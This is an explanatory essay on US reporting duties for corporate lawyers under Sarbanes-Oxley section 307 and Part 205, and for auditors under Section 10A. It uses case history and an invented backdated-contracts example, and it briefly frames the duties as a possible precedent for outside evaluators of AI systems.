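# Mandatory reporting duties for corporate lawyers and auditors, and whether they could bind evaluators of AI systems

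## Why lawyers and auditors were given duties to report corporate wrongdoing

In the United States, lawyers who do securities work for public companies and auditors who check those companies' accounts have a legal duty to report evidence of serious wrongdoing by the company that pays them. Lawyers must report it inside the company, going up to the board of directors if necessary. Auditors must do the same and, if the company still does nothing, make sure the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is told. The SEC oversees the securities markets and every "issuer", meaning a company that registers its securities with the SEC or has to file reports with it. Congress created the auditors' duty in 1995 and the lawyers' duty in 2002. The two duties also offer a precedent for the newer question of what outside organisations that test advanced AI systems should do when they find something alarming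 at a company that pays them or gives them access.

A company acts through its managers, who sign the contracts, keep the books and write the reports that investors read. When a company breaks the law, it is usually because a manager chose to break it or let it happen. Professionals who work with the managers, such as the lawyer who drafts the documents and the auditor who examines the ledgers, are often best placed to notice. But managers choose the lawyers, and for most of the twentieth century they chose the auditors too. A lawyer who challenges the chief executive therefore risks losing future work.

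American law addresses part of this problem by defining a company lawyer's client as the company, not the executives who assign the work. Senator John Edwards of North Carolina, who had practised law for 20 years, said "your client is the corporation" in a speech on 18 June recorded in the Congressional Record (2002). He complained that some corporate lawyers had come to care more about their weekly squash game with the chief executive than about the shareholders.

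The principle establishes where the lawyer's loyalty lies, but not whom the lawyer should talk to, since a corporation can act only through people. In practice the highest authority in the company is its board of directors, which the shareholders elect and which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The board's audit committee, a small group of directors, oversees the accounts and deals with the auditor. Directors who don't work for the company have less reason than its finance chief to protect false accounts, though they may know the executives well and depend on them for nearly everything they learn about the company.

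"Reporting up" means telling successively higher people inside the company, up to the board, and "reporting out" means telling someone outside it, usually the regulator. *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) bases its analysis of lawyers' duties on this distinction. Most of the dispute over those duties concerns reporting out. Information that a lawyer reports up stays with the client, but once the lawyer reports it out, the client permanently loses control of it.

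### What a gatekeeper can withhold

The theory behind both duties comes from a general question about law enforcement. In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor benefit most from it, but might be able to prevent it. A gatekeeper, in the usual sense, is an outside professional whose cooperation a company needs and who can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate, whereas a whistleblower stops it by telling someone. A public company has to file audited accounts, so an auditor can block false ones by refusing to sign, without reporting anything to the authorities. Lawyers have similar power when a deal can't close without their written opinion that everything is in order.

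The traditional view is that a gatekeeper will refuse a paying client to protect its own reputation. John Coffee's *Understanding Enron* (2002) describes auditors, securities analysts and lawyers as "reputational intermediaries" who pledge their reputations to vouch for information that investors can't easily check. Suppose an audit firm has 1,000 clients of equal size, each providing 0.1% of its fees. If the firm vouches for one client's false accounts and the truth comes out, its signature loses value for the other 999. No single client's fees should therefore be enough to persuade the firm to stay silent.

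The calculation is different for a partner whose whole practice is one large client. It also depends on the penalty for getting caught. Coffee argues that this penalty fell in the 1990s while the rewards for going along with managers rose, so more companies manipulated their earnings and later had to restate them. Courts and Congress had made it harder for investors to sue accountants and lawyers over a client's fraud, and audit firms were earning more from consulting for the companies they audited. Coffee calls Enron a "maddeningly idiosyncratic" case that is not by itself evidence of systematic failure.

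Concern for reputation can even make lawyers less willing to stand up to management. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, pointed out in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance* (2022) that lawyers compete to be seen as problem-solvers, and that a lawyer's reputation may suffer if they don't give management the answer it wants. Lawyers win work through their reputation among executives, who may themselves have something to hide.

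Refusal is also a weak safeguard because when a lawyer quietly resigns, the company hires a replacement who doesn't know why the job was vacant. The first lawyer avoids taking part in the wrongdoing, but shareholders are no better off. A duty to report addresses this gap by requiring the professional who has seen the problem to pass the knowledge on before leaving, or instead of leaving.

### The watchdog and the confidential adviser

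Auditors and lawyers are both gatekeepers, but their roles differ, which explains why Congress asked more of auditors. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the two roles in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984). The tax authorities had found $7,830 of questionable payments at the oil company Amerada Hess and opened a criminal investigation. They demanded the papers in which Amerada's auditor, Arthur Young, had assessed weaknesses in the company's tax positions. Amerada told the auditor to refuse. An appeals court partly sided with the company and created a special protection for such papers.

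The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. It reasoned that a lawyer is a confidential adviser and advocate whose job is to present the client's case in the best light. An independent auditor, the Court said, has a "public watchdog" function, certifying accounts for people outside the company, and so "owes ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders" and to the investing public.

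The appeals court had worried that companies would stop being frank with their auditors if the government could read the auditors' notes. The Supreme Court replied that an auditor who suspects management of holding back can decline to give a clean opinion, and that no responsible management would run that risk. This is a good reply for auditors, but only because the company needs their opinion. A company doesn't have to publish a lawyer's certificate with its annual report. If its managers stop confiding in their lawyers, they may get worse advice, but investors won't see anything wrong. The worry about frankness is therefore more serious for lawyers than for auditors.

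The contrast isn't absolute, though, because securities lawyers also help write the documents investors rely on. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) makes this point in explaining why these lawyers' integrity matters to the public.

Two rules protect what a client tells a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege, a rule of evidence, keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of court proceedings if they were made for the purpose of legal advice. The duty of confidentiality, a rule of professional conduct, covers far more. It forbids the lawyer to reveal information about the client's affairs, whatever its source, in or out of court. If a supplier tells a company's lawyer that the company has been faking invoices, the conversation isn't privileged, because the supplier isn't the client, but the lawyer still has to keep it confidential.

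Both rules have limits. Privilege doesn't cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. Confidentiality rules vary by state because state authorities license and discipline lawyers, usually under rules adapted from the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules. Until 1974, according to Cramton and colleagues, the ABA's code required lawyers to disclose a fraud that a client had committed with their help and refused to put right. The ABA then instructed lawyers to keep quiet instead, and its governing body repeatedly rejected proposals to loosen the rule, as late as August 2001. By 2002, most states had departed from the ABA's rule and allowed lawyers to disclose at least some client frauds.

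Auditors' professional rules also require them to keep client information confidential, but federal law recognises no accountant-client privilege. The Supreme Court held this in 1973 and repeated it in *Arthur Young*.

### Lawyers who stayed silent

The SEC first tested lawyers' responsibilities in court in a case about National Student Marketing, which sold goods to students and used its fast-rising shares to buy other businesses. The shares rose from $6 in the spring of 1968 to $144 in December 1969. By 1972 they had fallen to about $2.25, equivalent to roughly $9 before two share splits. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint For Injunctive And Other Relief* (1972) named two law firms as defendants alongside the company and its auditors, Peat Marwick.

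The part of the case that went to trial concerned the afternoon of 31 October 1969, when National Student Marketing was due to merge with an insurance group, Interstate National. Interstate's shareholders had approved the deal after seeing nine-month accounts that showed a profit of about $700,000. The merger agreement required a "comfort letter" in which the auditors would state that they knew of no reason to make material changes to those accounts. The closing meeting began at 2 p.m. without the letter. At about 2.15 a Peat Marwick partner dictated it over the telephone, listing three adjustments of $500,000, $300,000 and $84,000, which together turned the profit into a loss.

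When the letter arrived at 2.15, Interstate's president and its two lawyers read it and withdrew to talk. They had until 4 p.m. to file the merger papers. Going back to the shareholders with correct figures would have taken them past the agreement's deadline, and calling the merger off would have hurt the share price and might have got the directors sued. After National Student Marketing's executives assured them that the year's earnings would come out as predicted, they closed the deal, and some of them sold shares in the merged company straight afterwards. Judge Barrington Parker (1978), in *SEC. and Exchange Com'n v. Nat. Student Marketing*, found that the president, the two lawyers and their firm had all violated the securities laws. But he refused the SEC's request for an injunction because the SEC had not shown that they were likely to do it again. The ruling was a warning to lawyers,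 but it gave them little guidance on what to do if a similar letter arrived shortly before a deadline.

The SEC tried to supply the guidance itself in 1981, in a disciplinary case against two lawyers, William Carter and Charles Johnson. Their client had misstated its earnings prospects in press releases and filings, and the lawyers had failed to get the statements corrected. An administrative judge found that they had aided the client's violations. The SEC reversed that finding and imposed no sanction, reasoning that existing ethical standards didn't clearly forbid what they had done. It then announced a standard for future cases, aimed at any lawyer who had "capitulated to the desires of a strong-willed, but misguided client". A lawyer who learns that a client is engaged in a "substantial and continuing failure" to make required disclosures must take prompt steps to end it. Advising the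 client to disclose is enough at first. If that doesn't work, the lawyer has to do more, for example by going to the board or enlisting other managers.

This standard amounted to a duty to report up, and the bar fought it hard. The SEC never withdrew it but became reluctant to apply it. The agency's general counsel said in a speech that it had neither the time nor the expertise to write a code of conduct for lawyers. By 1988 the SEC was generally disciplining lawyers only after another proceeding had found a securities violation. In 1992 it reported on a securities firm whose chief legal officer had learned of a crime by a colleague. It concluded that an officer in that position must take steps that could include telling the board, resigning or going to the regulators. But the report addressed only one firm, and no general rule followed.

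Congress dealt with auditors first, adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. The section sets out what auditors must do when they come across illegal acts and provides a route to the SEC if the company won't act. Auditors were the easier case because their role was already that of a watchdog and they had no attorney-client privilege to lose. The same law also made it harder for investors to sue over securities fraud, so auditors gained a reporting duty just as the threat of lawsuits, an older pressure on them, was easing.

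### Enron and section 307

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud the following June. These were the most spectacular of many cases, and hundreds of issuers had to restate their accounts, according to Merritt Fox's *Gatekeeper Failures*. Coffee told Multinational Monitor in 2002 that some managers will always overstate their income, and that the question was why the gatekeepers hadn't caught it. Enron's auditors withdrew their certificate only about a month before the company failed, after deciding that three years of earnings needed restating.

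Most of the anger fell on accountants. But in March 2002, about forty legal scholars wrote to the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, asking for a rule that would require securities lawyers to report unremedied violations to the board. The SEC's general counsel replied that Congress should make a change that large. After reading the exchange, Senator Edwards wrote to Pitt in June to ask whether the SEC would act and, if not, whether it would help draft a law. Three weeks later he still had no answer, and on 10 July he offered an amendment to the accounting reform bill then before the Senate.

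The sponsors described the problem in a debate printed in the Congressional Record. Edwards argued that wherever executives and accountants are at work, lawyers are "virtually always there looking over their shoulder". Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, recalled that a judge had asked of the lawyers and accountants around the financier Charles Keating, "Where were these professionals?" Michael Enzi, an accountant, admitted feeling that his profession had been picked on, and deservedly. But he said a lawyer had drawn up the documents in almost every one of the transactions at issue, and it seemed only right that lawyers should have a standard too.

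The amendment required the SEC to set minimum standards of conduct for lawyers, including a rule that a lawyer with evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive, and then to the board or a committee of independent directors if that officer did not respond appropriately. A violation was material if a reasonable investor would want to know about it. Only the SEC could enforce the rule, and nobody gained a right to sue. Enzi stressed that the reports would stay inside the company, which made the duty lighter than the one auditors already had. He called the claim that it would breach privilege "ludicrous" because the board acts for the client, so a lawyer who reports to it reveals nothing to outsiders. Mitch McConnell supported the amendment but tried to attach an unrelated provision on lawyers' fees.

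The ABA lobbied against the provision, arguing that the states could be trusted to regulate lawyers. Cramton and colleagues find that hard to believe, because they knew of only a few cases in which a state bar had disciplined a securities lawyer at a big firm who had not first been convicted of a crime. Enzi had reached the same view, though he usually preferred to leave the professions to the states. The provision became section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in force from 30 July 2002. Edwards's first draft covered a violation of law. The final wording covers a material violation of securities law, a "breach of fiduciary duty" (a betrayal of the loyalty or care that managers and directors owe the company) or a "similar violation".

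Robert Hirshon, the ABA's president, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Attorneys Fear Being Turned Into Informers* that the bill was flawed and would have unintended consequences. The bar was uneasy partly because section 307 opens by ordering the SEC to issue "rules", in the plural, and mentions reporting up as only one of them. The SEC used this latitude in a draft it published in November 2002. Under the draft, a lawyer whose warnings had failed would in some circumstances have had to resign and notify the SEC of the resignation, a step known as noisy withdrawal.

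## What the lawyer's rule requires, step by step

The SEC adopted its final rules for lawyers on 29 January 2003, and they took effect on 5 August. They form Part 205 of Title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations and are known as Part 205. The SEC received 167 comment letters on the draft and conceded several points, including noisy withdrawal, which it set aside for further comment. It discussed each provision and answered its critics in the release that accompanied the final text.

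An invented example shows how the provisions fit together. Walsh is an in-house lawyer at a listed software company. She works directly under the chief legal officer and helps prepare the annual report the company files with the SEC. In late January she notices that six sales contracts dated 30 December didn't reach the customers until mid-January. Together they are worth $9 million. Without them, the company would have missed the revenue forecast it gave investors for the year just ended.

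### Which lawyers the rule covers

Part 205 applies to lawyers "appearing and practicing before the Commission" for an issuer. Many of these lawyers never deal with the SEC in person. A lawyer meets the SEC's definition by doing business with the agency, representing an issuer in an SEC investigation or proceeding, giving advice on US securities law about a document that the lawyer has notice will be filed, or advising on whether something has to be filed.

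The rule covers Walsh because she gives securities-law advice on the annual report, whether or not she signs it. The ABA had wanted to limit the rule to lawyers with significant responsibility for a company's compliance with securities law or with the law in general. A group of 50 academics backed the wider definition, warning that if only lawyers who signed filings had to report, managers would have lawyers sign as little as possible.

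The lawyer must also be providing legal services to the issuer within an attorney-client relationship, so the rule doesn't cover people who hold a law licence but work in sales or finance. The relationship can exist without a written agreement. The SEC treats whether it exists as a question of federal law that depends mostly on what the lawyer and the company expected of each other. A lawyer for a subsidiary that the parent company controls counts as representing the parent when working at the parent's behest or for its benefit. Cramton and colleagues think the word "control" will cause problems. One law firm allegedly gave Enron substantial legal advice while formally representing only its finance chief and some related entities, and Part 205 might not cover a firm in that position.

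The rule's reach is also unclear for lawyers who specialise in other fields. Suppose an environmental lawyer has evidence that a company is breaking pollution law, yet supplies a paragraph for the annual report suggesting that it isn't. Part 205 covers advice "in respect of" securities law. The lawyer has a duty to report if that phrase includes any advice relevant to securities law, but not if it means only advice about securities law itself. Cramton and colleagues favour the broader reading, since investors would certainly care about the violation.

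Foreign parties sent 44 of the 167 letters, and the SEC exempted many foreign lawyers. To qualify, a lawyer must be licensed outside the United States and must not practise US law. The lawyer's SEC work must also be either incidental to a foreign practice or done in consultation with a US lawyer. A Canadian lawyer who advises alone on an SEC filing therefore falls under the rule, but could avoid it by consulting a New York lawyer. The rule does not specify how close the consultation must be, and Cramton and colleagues worry that companies could route work through foreign lawyers to avoid reporting. Part 205 also excuses lawyers practising abroad from any step that local law forbids.

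### How strong the evidence must be

The duty begins when a lawyer "becomes aware" of evidence of a material violation by the company or by anyone acting for it. The violation must be one of the three kinds listed in section 307 and must be of federal or state law, not foreign law. An annual report would very probably qualify if it falsely reported $9 million of January sales as December sales, making it appear that the company had met a forecast it had missed.

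Under the SEC's definition, the evidence must be credible, and strong enough that it would be unreasonable "for a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a violation is "reasonably likely". Cramton and colleagues found this definition hard to read aloud to audiences without stumbling or chuckling.

The rule has two tests, one inside the other. The inner test is how likely a violation is. According to the SEC, "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility, but not necessarily more likely than not. Members of its staff, speaking for themselves, have put the probability at 20% to 40%. The outer test is how much room there is for disagreement. A lawyer has no duty to report if a competent lawyer could look at the evidence and reasonably think the chance of a violation was negligible, even if most lawyers would be worried.

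One contract with an odd date wouldn't meet this standard, because somebody may have typed the wrong month. Six contracts with the same date, all signed in January and all needed to reach the forecast, are much harder to explain. If Walsh also finds an email from the sales director asking a customer to "put December on it", she has to report.

The SEC chose the double negative because it thought several different decisions could be reasonable on the same facts. What is reasonable depends on the lawyer's experience, the time available, the lawyer's familiarity with the client and whether there are colleagues to consult. The wording was also a compromise. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented wanted the duty to begin only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation, but the SEC insisted on an objective test based on what a competent lawyer would conclude.

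Cramton and colleagues reply that the wording leaves the requirement "nearly an empty shell". Lawyers are trained to find lawful explanations for bad facts, and they have strong motives to do so when the alternative is reporting a client's managers. To discipline a lawyer who didn't report, the SEC has to prove that it was unreasonable not to conclude that a violation was reasonably likely. An insurer of law firms had already told the SEC that most lawyers take "likely" to mean probable, which gives the accused lawyer another defence. The three professors proposed a plainer test, under which a lawyer must report information that a prudent and competent lawyer, acting reasonably, would consider credible evidence of a material violation.

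The two versions would probably give the same answer in a case as stark as Walsh's, but they differ in grey areas. Congress presumably had those areas in mind when it asked for reports of "evidence" of violations. The ABA's model rule on corporate clients, by contrast, applies only when a lawyer "knows" of wrongdoing. Even after the ABA strengthened it in August 2003, the rule required a definite violation likely to cause substantial injury to the company itself.

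The bar takes a more favorable view of Part 205. Moser and Keller (2004), who both held senior posts on ABA committees dealing with securities law, report in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* that lawyers and their clients had generally accepted the reporting-up rules because they didn't depart much from state ethics rules. Their observation doesn't settle much, since state bars hardly ever enforced those ethics rules, as Cramton and colleagues point out. Lawyers may have accepted Part 205 because it required little new of them.

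Moser and Keller's one complaint about Part 205's breadth is that, unlike the ABA's rule, it isn't limited to matters related to the lawyer's work for the client. Some critics fear that employees will tell lawyers less if anything they mention might be reported up the ladder. Cramton and colleagues answer that the sensible reading confines the duty to the lawyer's SEC work, though the text doesn't say so.

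Part 205 also doesn't specify whether a lawyer who sees something suspicious has to look further before he or she "becomes aware" of a violation. Cramton and colleagues want "aware" to cover lawyers who recklessly ignore warning signs. They cite the fraud at the leasing company OPM, whose law firm kept representing it after learning that its two managers had been kiting cheques, and despite a letter from the departing finance chief describing many of its transactions as fraudulent.

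The rule also doesn't combine what different lawyers know. If three law firms each see two of the six backdated contracts, none may have enough evidence to report. Part 205 refers only to individual lawyers. Cramton and colleagues would extend it to firms and hold each firm responsible for the combined knowledge of its people. Otherwise, they argue, a firm has an incentive to divide the work so that nobody knows all the facts.

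### From the chief legal officer to the board

Walsh has to report what she found "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If she reasonably believes that telling them would be futile, perhaps because emails show that both ordered the backdating, she may go straight to the directors.

A lawyer can make the report by telephone, because the rule doesn't require a written record. The SEC's draft had required lawyers to document their reports and the replies, on the theory that people would think harder if they had to write things down. The SEC also thought records would protect lawyers. It cited a young lawyer who had resigned from his firm over a client's filing and written a memo explaining why. A court later dropped him from the lawsuit because the memo showed that he had taken no part in the fraud. But almost all the comments on the proposed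 requirement were hostile. Some lawyers predicted that managers would be less candid with a lawyer who was taking notes, and one warned of a "treasure trove of selectively damning evidence" for anyone who sued the company. The SEC dropped the requirement. Lawyers may still keep notes and use them to defend their own conduct, but if they don't, there may be nothing to show years later whether anyone made a report.

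The chief legal officer then has to make whatever inquiry he reasonably believes is appropriate. If he determines there was no violation, he must tell Walsh and explain why. Otherwise he must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately, and tell her what it is doing.

Suppose he writes back that outside counsel is reviewing the contracts. Whether Walsh can leave it there depends on the definition of an "appropriate response". It is a reply that lets her reasonably believe one of three things:

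- No material violation has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The company has taken suitable steps to stop or prevent the violation, or to put it right and make a repeat less likely.
- With the consent of the board or a suitable committee of directors, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence, and has either substantially carried out that lawyer's recommendations or learned that the lawyer could properly assert a "colorable defense", meaning an arguable one, in any investigation or proceeding.

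The chief legal officer's message doesn't meet any of these conditions. Nobody has established that the contracts are genuine or corrected the accounts. A lawyer is reviewing the evidence, but Walsh doesn't know whether the directors agreed to the review, and it hasn't yet produced recommendations or a defence. The officer's assurance that everything is fine wouldn't be enough either. Some commenters wanted a reporting lawyer to be able to rely completely on such an assurance, but the SEC said that it "cannot be dispositive", because a company could otherwise end any inquiry with a one-line denial.

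Walsh doesn't have to go over his head immediately, because the company has a "reasonable time" to respond. Part 205 doesn't say how long that is, although the SEC explained that it includes time to finish repairs already under way. In this case the annual report sets a practical limit. If the company is going to file it in five weeks with the $9 million included, waiting six weeks would let the violation happen. Walsh would do well to ask who hired the outside firm, whether the audit committee agreed, whether the same firm had worked on the contracts, and when it will finish.

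If she gets no adequate answer in time, she has to take the evidence to the audit committee. If the company doesn't have one, she has to take it to another committee of independent directors or, if there is none, to the full board. If she thinks the directors haven't responded appropriately either, she has to explain why to them, the chief legal officer and the chief executive. Part 205 doesn't require her to do more. If the company fires her for reporting, she may tell the board, which makes it harder for a chief legal officer to stop a report by dismissing the lawyer who made it.

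### The colorable defense

Suppose instead that the audit committee consented to the review, and the outside firm advises that it could defend the contracts by arguing that the customers had committed by telephone in December, so the date on the paper reflects a real deal. The firm doesn't predict that the argument would succeed. This still counts as the third kind of appropriate response, so Walsh can drop the matter even if she thinks it more likely than not that the company is about to mislead its investors.

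Cramton and colleagues call this "indefensible". A lawyer in court may make any argument that isn't frivolous, which is a very low standard. They quote a Boston litigator whose test was whether anybody in the office giggled. That is tolerable in court because an opposing lawyer will attack the argument and a judge will rule on it. There is no opposing lawyer or judge when a lawyer privately advises a company on what to put in its annual report. A company is liable in a civil securities case if the evidence makes a violation more likely than not. An arguable defence is therefore poor evidence that the company is obeying the law, and lawyers who treat it as good evidence could expose both the client and themselves to liability.

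They find further openings in the wording:

- No investigation has to be pending or even likely, so managers could collect an opinion in advance and shop around for a firm willing to give it.
- The lawyer who gives the opinion has only to "review" the evidence, and could be an employee of the company or a member of the firm that worked on the suspect deal.
- "A" colorable defense might be that the time limit for suing has passed, or it might protect one employee and leave the company with no defence at all.
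- Nothing reopens the matter if the reviewing lawyer later discovers that the defence is false.

The SEC adopted the provision because commenters had warned that if lawyers might themselves have to report, companies would be slower to hire them to investigate problems, and lawyers defending a company against the SEC would do so less vigorously. The agency didn't want to "impair zealous advocacy". It pointed out that a lawyer before one of its own tribunals must certify, after reasonable inquiry, that a filing is well grounded in fact and rests on existing law or a good-faith argument for changing it. It also relied on the directors' consent to prevent a chief legal officer from hiring someone new to approve a weak defence. And it agreed with commenters that a company has no right to use a lawyer to conceal a continuing violation or plan another.

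Cramton and colleagues accept that the SEC had to protect advocates, but they think it could have done so with one sentence stating that nothing in the rules stops a lawyer in a real proceeding from presenting any defence that isn't frivolous. If a violation remained uncertain after an inquiry, the SEC could have required stronger evidence before a lawyer had to go to the board. A board can hear about a possible violation and still decide to fight the case.

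How far the provision weakens reporting up depends largely on what the directors must know before they consent. If they must see the evidence first, they already know everything Walsh would have told them, and the provision does little harm. But Part 205 doesn't define consent. Simon Lorne, a former general counsel of the SEC, suggested that blanket consent given in advance might be enough. On that reading, the outside firm could defend the six contracts without any director learning that they existed, and the critics would be right to call the provision an escape route. A court might well reject such a lenient reading, but until one does, a lawyer who would rather not report has a respectable argument for staying quiet.

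Part 205 also relieves the outside firm of much of its duty. If the chief legal officer hired it to investigate, the firm only has to report its findings to him, as long as he passes them on to the board or a suitable committee. He doesn't have to pass them on if he and the firm both reasonably believe that there was no violation. A firm hired to defend the company is exempt if the chief legal officer gives the directors reasonable and timely reports on how the case is going. Cramton and colleagues object that those reports don't have to mention new evidence. If the defence lawyers find a seventh backdated contract, this one from February, the directors might never hear of it.

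### Junior lawyers and compliance committees

A junior lawyer who works under another lawyer's direction satisfies Part 205 by reporting the evidence to that supervisor, who must then take the report further. If the supervisor doesn't, the junior lawyer may report up the ladder alone but isn't obliged to. The SEC refused to exempt junior lawyers entirely because they do much of the work and are at least as likely as their seniors to find the evidence.

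Walsh can't fulfill her duty this way, because lawyers who work directly under the chief legal officer don't count as subordinates. The SEC gave the example of a deputy general counsel, who must report to the general counsel and then, if the response isn't appropriate, to the directors. Without this exception, every in-house report could have stopped with the chief legal officer.

Companies can spare their lawyers most of these decisions by setting up a "qualified legal compliance committee". It needs at least one member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who don't work for the company. An existing committee can serve if it meets those conditions. The committee must have written procedures for handling reports in confidence, and the authority to investigate them and recommend a response by majority vote. If the company fails in any material respect to follow its recommendation,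 the committee may notify the SEC. The board can't create the committee to deal with a problem that has already come to light.

If there were such a committee, Walsh could fulfill her duty by giving it the evidence. She wouldn't have to judge whether the response was appropriate, which is the hardest thing Part 205 requires of a lawyer. The chief legal officer could also refer her report to the committee instead of running an inquiry himself.

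The SEC encouraged companies to form these committees and estimated that 20% of roughly 18,200 issuers, or 3,640, would do so. It had assumed 25% at the draft stage, but expected fewer after it set noisy withdrawal aside. *Survey Results* (2003), a poll published by an information service for corporate lawyers the month before the rule took effect, drew 176 responses and suggested even lower adoption. Asked about committees, 84.8% said they hadn't formed one and didn't intend to, though they might reconsider if the SEC required reporting out. Another 14% had given the job to the audit committee, and 1.2% to the governance committee. These figures may overstate adoption, because the question also asked whether any client had formed a committee, so a law firm with one such client among 50 could answer yes.

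Companies had reasons to hesitate before forming these committees. Commenters told the SEC that directors would be reluctant to serve because of the work and the risk of being sued, and the agency responded that service shouldn't increase a director's liability. In the same year, Fisch and Gentile judged in *The Qualified Legal Compliance Committee* that the committees were unlikely to be effective without the right incentives. Rosen (2005) studied the committees' slow spread in *Resistances to Reforming Corporate Governance*.

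### Telling the SEC, and the clash with state rules

Suppose Walsh's company has no such committee, and the audit committee has heard her out and done nothing. Part 205 allows her to tell the SEC without the company's consent, but doesn't require her to. She may reveal confidential information, as far as she reasonably believes necessary, for any of three purposes. The first is to prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The second is to stop the company from committing perjury or defrauding the SEC in an investigation or proceeding. The third is to remedy the consequences of a violation that has caused, or may cause, such an injury, if the company used her services to commit it. Walsh could rely on the first purpose before the annual report goes out, and on the third once it has gone out with her help.

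Commenters objected that clients would stop trusting their lawyers. The SEC answered that it had seen no evidence of harm in the many states that already allowed or required these disclosures. Moser and Keller, who opposed any duty to report out, did not object to this permission and noted that similar rules applied in all but eight states.

Disclosure may also waive the company's attorney-client privilege. The SEC had proposed a rule under which a company could share material with the agency under a confidentiality agreement and still keep it from everyone else. Several commenters doubted that the SEC could bind the courts to this, and the agency withdrew the proposal, though it promised to keep signing and defending such agreements. A company that hands over its outside firm's report on the six contracts therefore risks shareholders obtaining it and using it in a lawsuit.

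In a few places, such as the District of Columbia, local ethics rules forbade some of what Part 205 permits. Part 205 prevails over any state rule that conflicts with it, and a lawyer who follows it in good faith cannot be disciplined under an inconsistent state standard. Stricter state rules still apply, including those that require disclosure. The New York City bar told the SEC that section 307 did not authorise it to override state rules. Supporters replied that under the Constitution a properly adopted federal rule prevails over state law, whether or not Congress says so. The dispute continued after the rules were final. Cramton and colleagues describe three rounds, in which the Washington State bar issued an interim opinion, the SEC responded, and a committee of the California bar replied.

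The SEC expected conflicts to be rare, since Part 205 mostly follows what the states already allow, but they could still affect an individual lawyer's decision. If Walsh were licensed in one of the stricter jurisdictions, she would have a federal defence against discipline, but she would be risking her career on a regulation whose validity her bar might dispute. Since nothing obliges her to tell the SEC, staying silent would be safer.

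### Penalties

Only the SEC can enforce the rule, as Congress intended. It can seek the same civil penalties and other remedies as for any violation of the securities laws, and it can censure a lawyer or bar them from practising before it, temporarily or permanently. A bar could end a securities lawyer's career but, as Cramton and colleagues observe, would matter much less to a tax or environmental specialist.

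The SEC had said its draft gave investors no right to sue, but lawyers wanted the text to say so. One insurer predicted that the draft could raise malpractice premiums by 10% to 50%. The final version protects law firms and issuers, as well as individual lawyers, from investor suits under the rule. It still allows older kinds of claim, such as malpractice suits, but the right to bring those usually belongs to the company. Cramton and colleagues note that managers seldom sue their own company's lawyers unless the company goes bankrupt or gets new owners. If Walsh had put the six contracts back in the drawer, shareholders who lost money on the false accounts couldn't have sued her under Part 205. She would have faced a penalty under it only if the SEC had found out and brought a case.

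## What the auditor's duty requires, step by step

Part 205 lets Walsh stop once the directors have heard about the six backdated contracts and she has told them why their response falls short. The company's auditor may have to go further, because under Section 10A the matter can reach the SEC even if the directors want to keep it quiet. Section 10A is in the U.S. Code at *§ 78j–1*, and the SEC added the details in Rule 10A-1, published with an explanatory release in the Federal Register (1997).

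Much of Section 10A turned existing professional standards into law. Those standards already required auditors to look for some kinds of illegal act and to inform the client's managers and directors. Congress added the requirement to act "as soon as practicable" and the route for reporting to the SEC. In a 1992 report on an earlier version of the bill, a House committee said the aim was to warn the SEC earlier of certain illegal acts.

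The duty falls on the audit firm, whereas Part 205 binds lawyers individually. If three members of an audit team each see a different two of the six contracts, the firm will struggle to argue that it didn't know about all six.

### What an audit has to look for

Every audit of an issuer's accounts must include steps that give the auditor "reasonable assurance" of catching any illegal act that has a direct and material effect on the figures. It must also include procedures to identify important dealings with related parties, such as a supplier owned by the chief executive's brother, and an assessment of whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year. These requirements also apply to foreign companies if the Exchange Act requires an audit of their accounts.

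The word "direct" limits which illegal acts the auditor must look for. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its staff's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) gives breaches of tax and pension law as examples of violations with a direct effect. If a company underpays its tax, the tax figure in its accounts is wrong. Violations with an indirect effect have more to do with how the company operates. Sidley's *PCAOB Closes Comment Period on Proposal to Expand Auditor Responsibility* (2023) gives examples from safety, environmental, cybersecurity, privacy and antitrust law.

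Suppose Walsh's company also sells its users' location data, in breach of a privacy law. The accounts correctly record the money it earns. The violation affects them only through any resulting fine or lawsuit, and an ordinary audit includes no procedures designed to find such violations. The PCAOB (2023) proposed abolishing the distinction between direct and indirect violations because indirect ones can also lead to very large fines, but it shelved the plan in November 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Rightly Paused New Plan for Illegal Act Reporting* (2024) supports that decision.

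An audit is supposed to catch problems like the backdated contracts, because they put $9 million of revenue in the wrong year. But the auditor has to provide only reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and could miss the backdating without breaking the law if the sales director forged the paperwork well enough.

Auditors also come across violations they weren't looking for. They read board minutes, letters from regulators and legal bills, and they have to ask managers and the audit committee about any tips or complaints concerning the company's financial reporting. A large bill from a privacy law firm might lead the audit team to the data sales. Once the team knows about the sales, it can't ignore them just because their effect on the accounts is indirect.

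### From a suspicion to the audit committee

The auditor must act on information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", whether or not the act seems material. An illegal act is a breach of any law or any regulation with the force of law. This threshold for acting is much lower than Part 205's, which requires credible evidence of a material violation.

*Investigation and Reporting Obligations Under Section 10A* (DiBianco and Lawrence, 2007), by two lawyers at Skadden, explains how broad the definition is. SEC staff have noted that it doesn't exclude employees' personal misconduct outside work. On a strict reading, an auditor who hears that a salesman may have cheated on his own taxes has to investigate. Some commenters asked the SEC to bring the definition closer to the narrower one in auditing standards, but the agency treated the request as outside the scope of its rulemaking.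 The settled cases that DiBianco and Lawrence reviewed suggest that the SEC concentrates on acts that directly affect the accounts.

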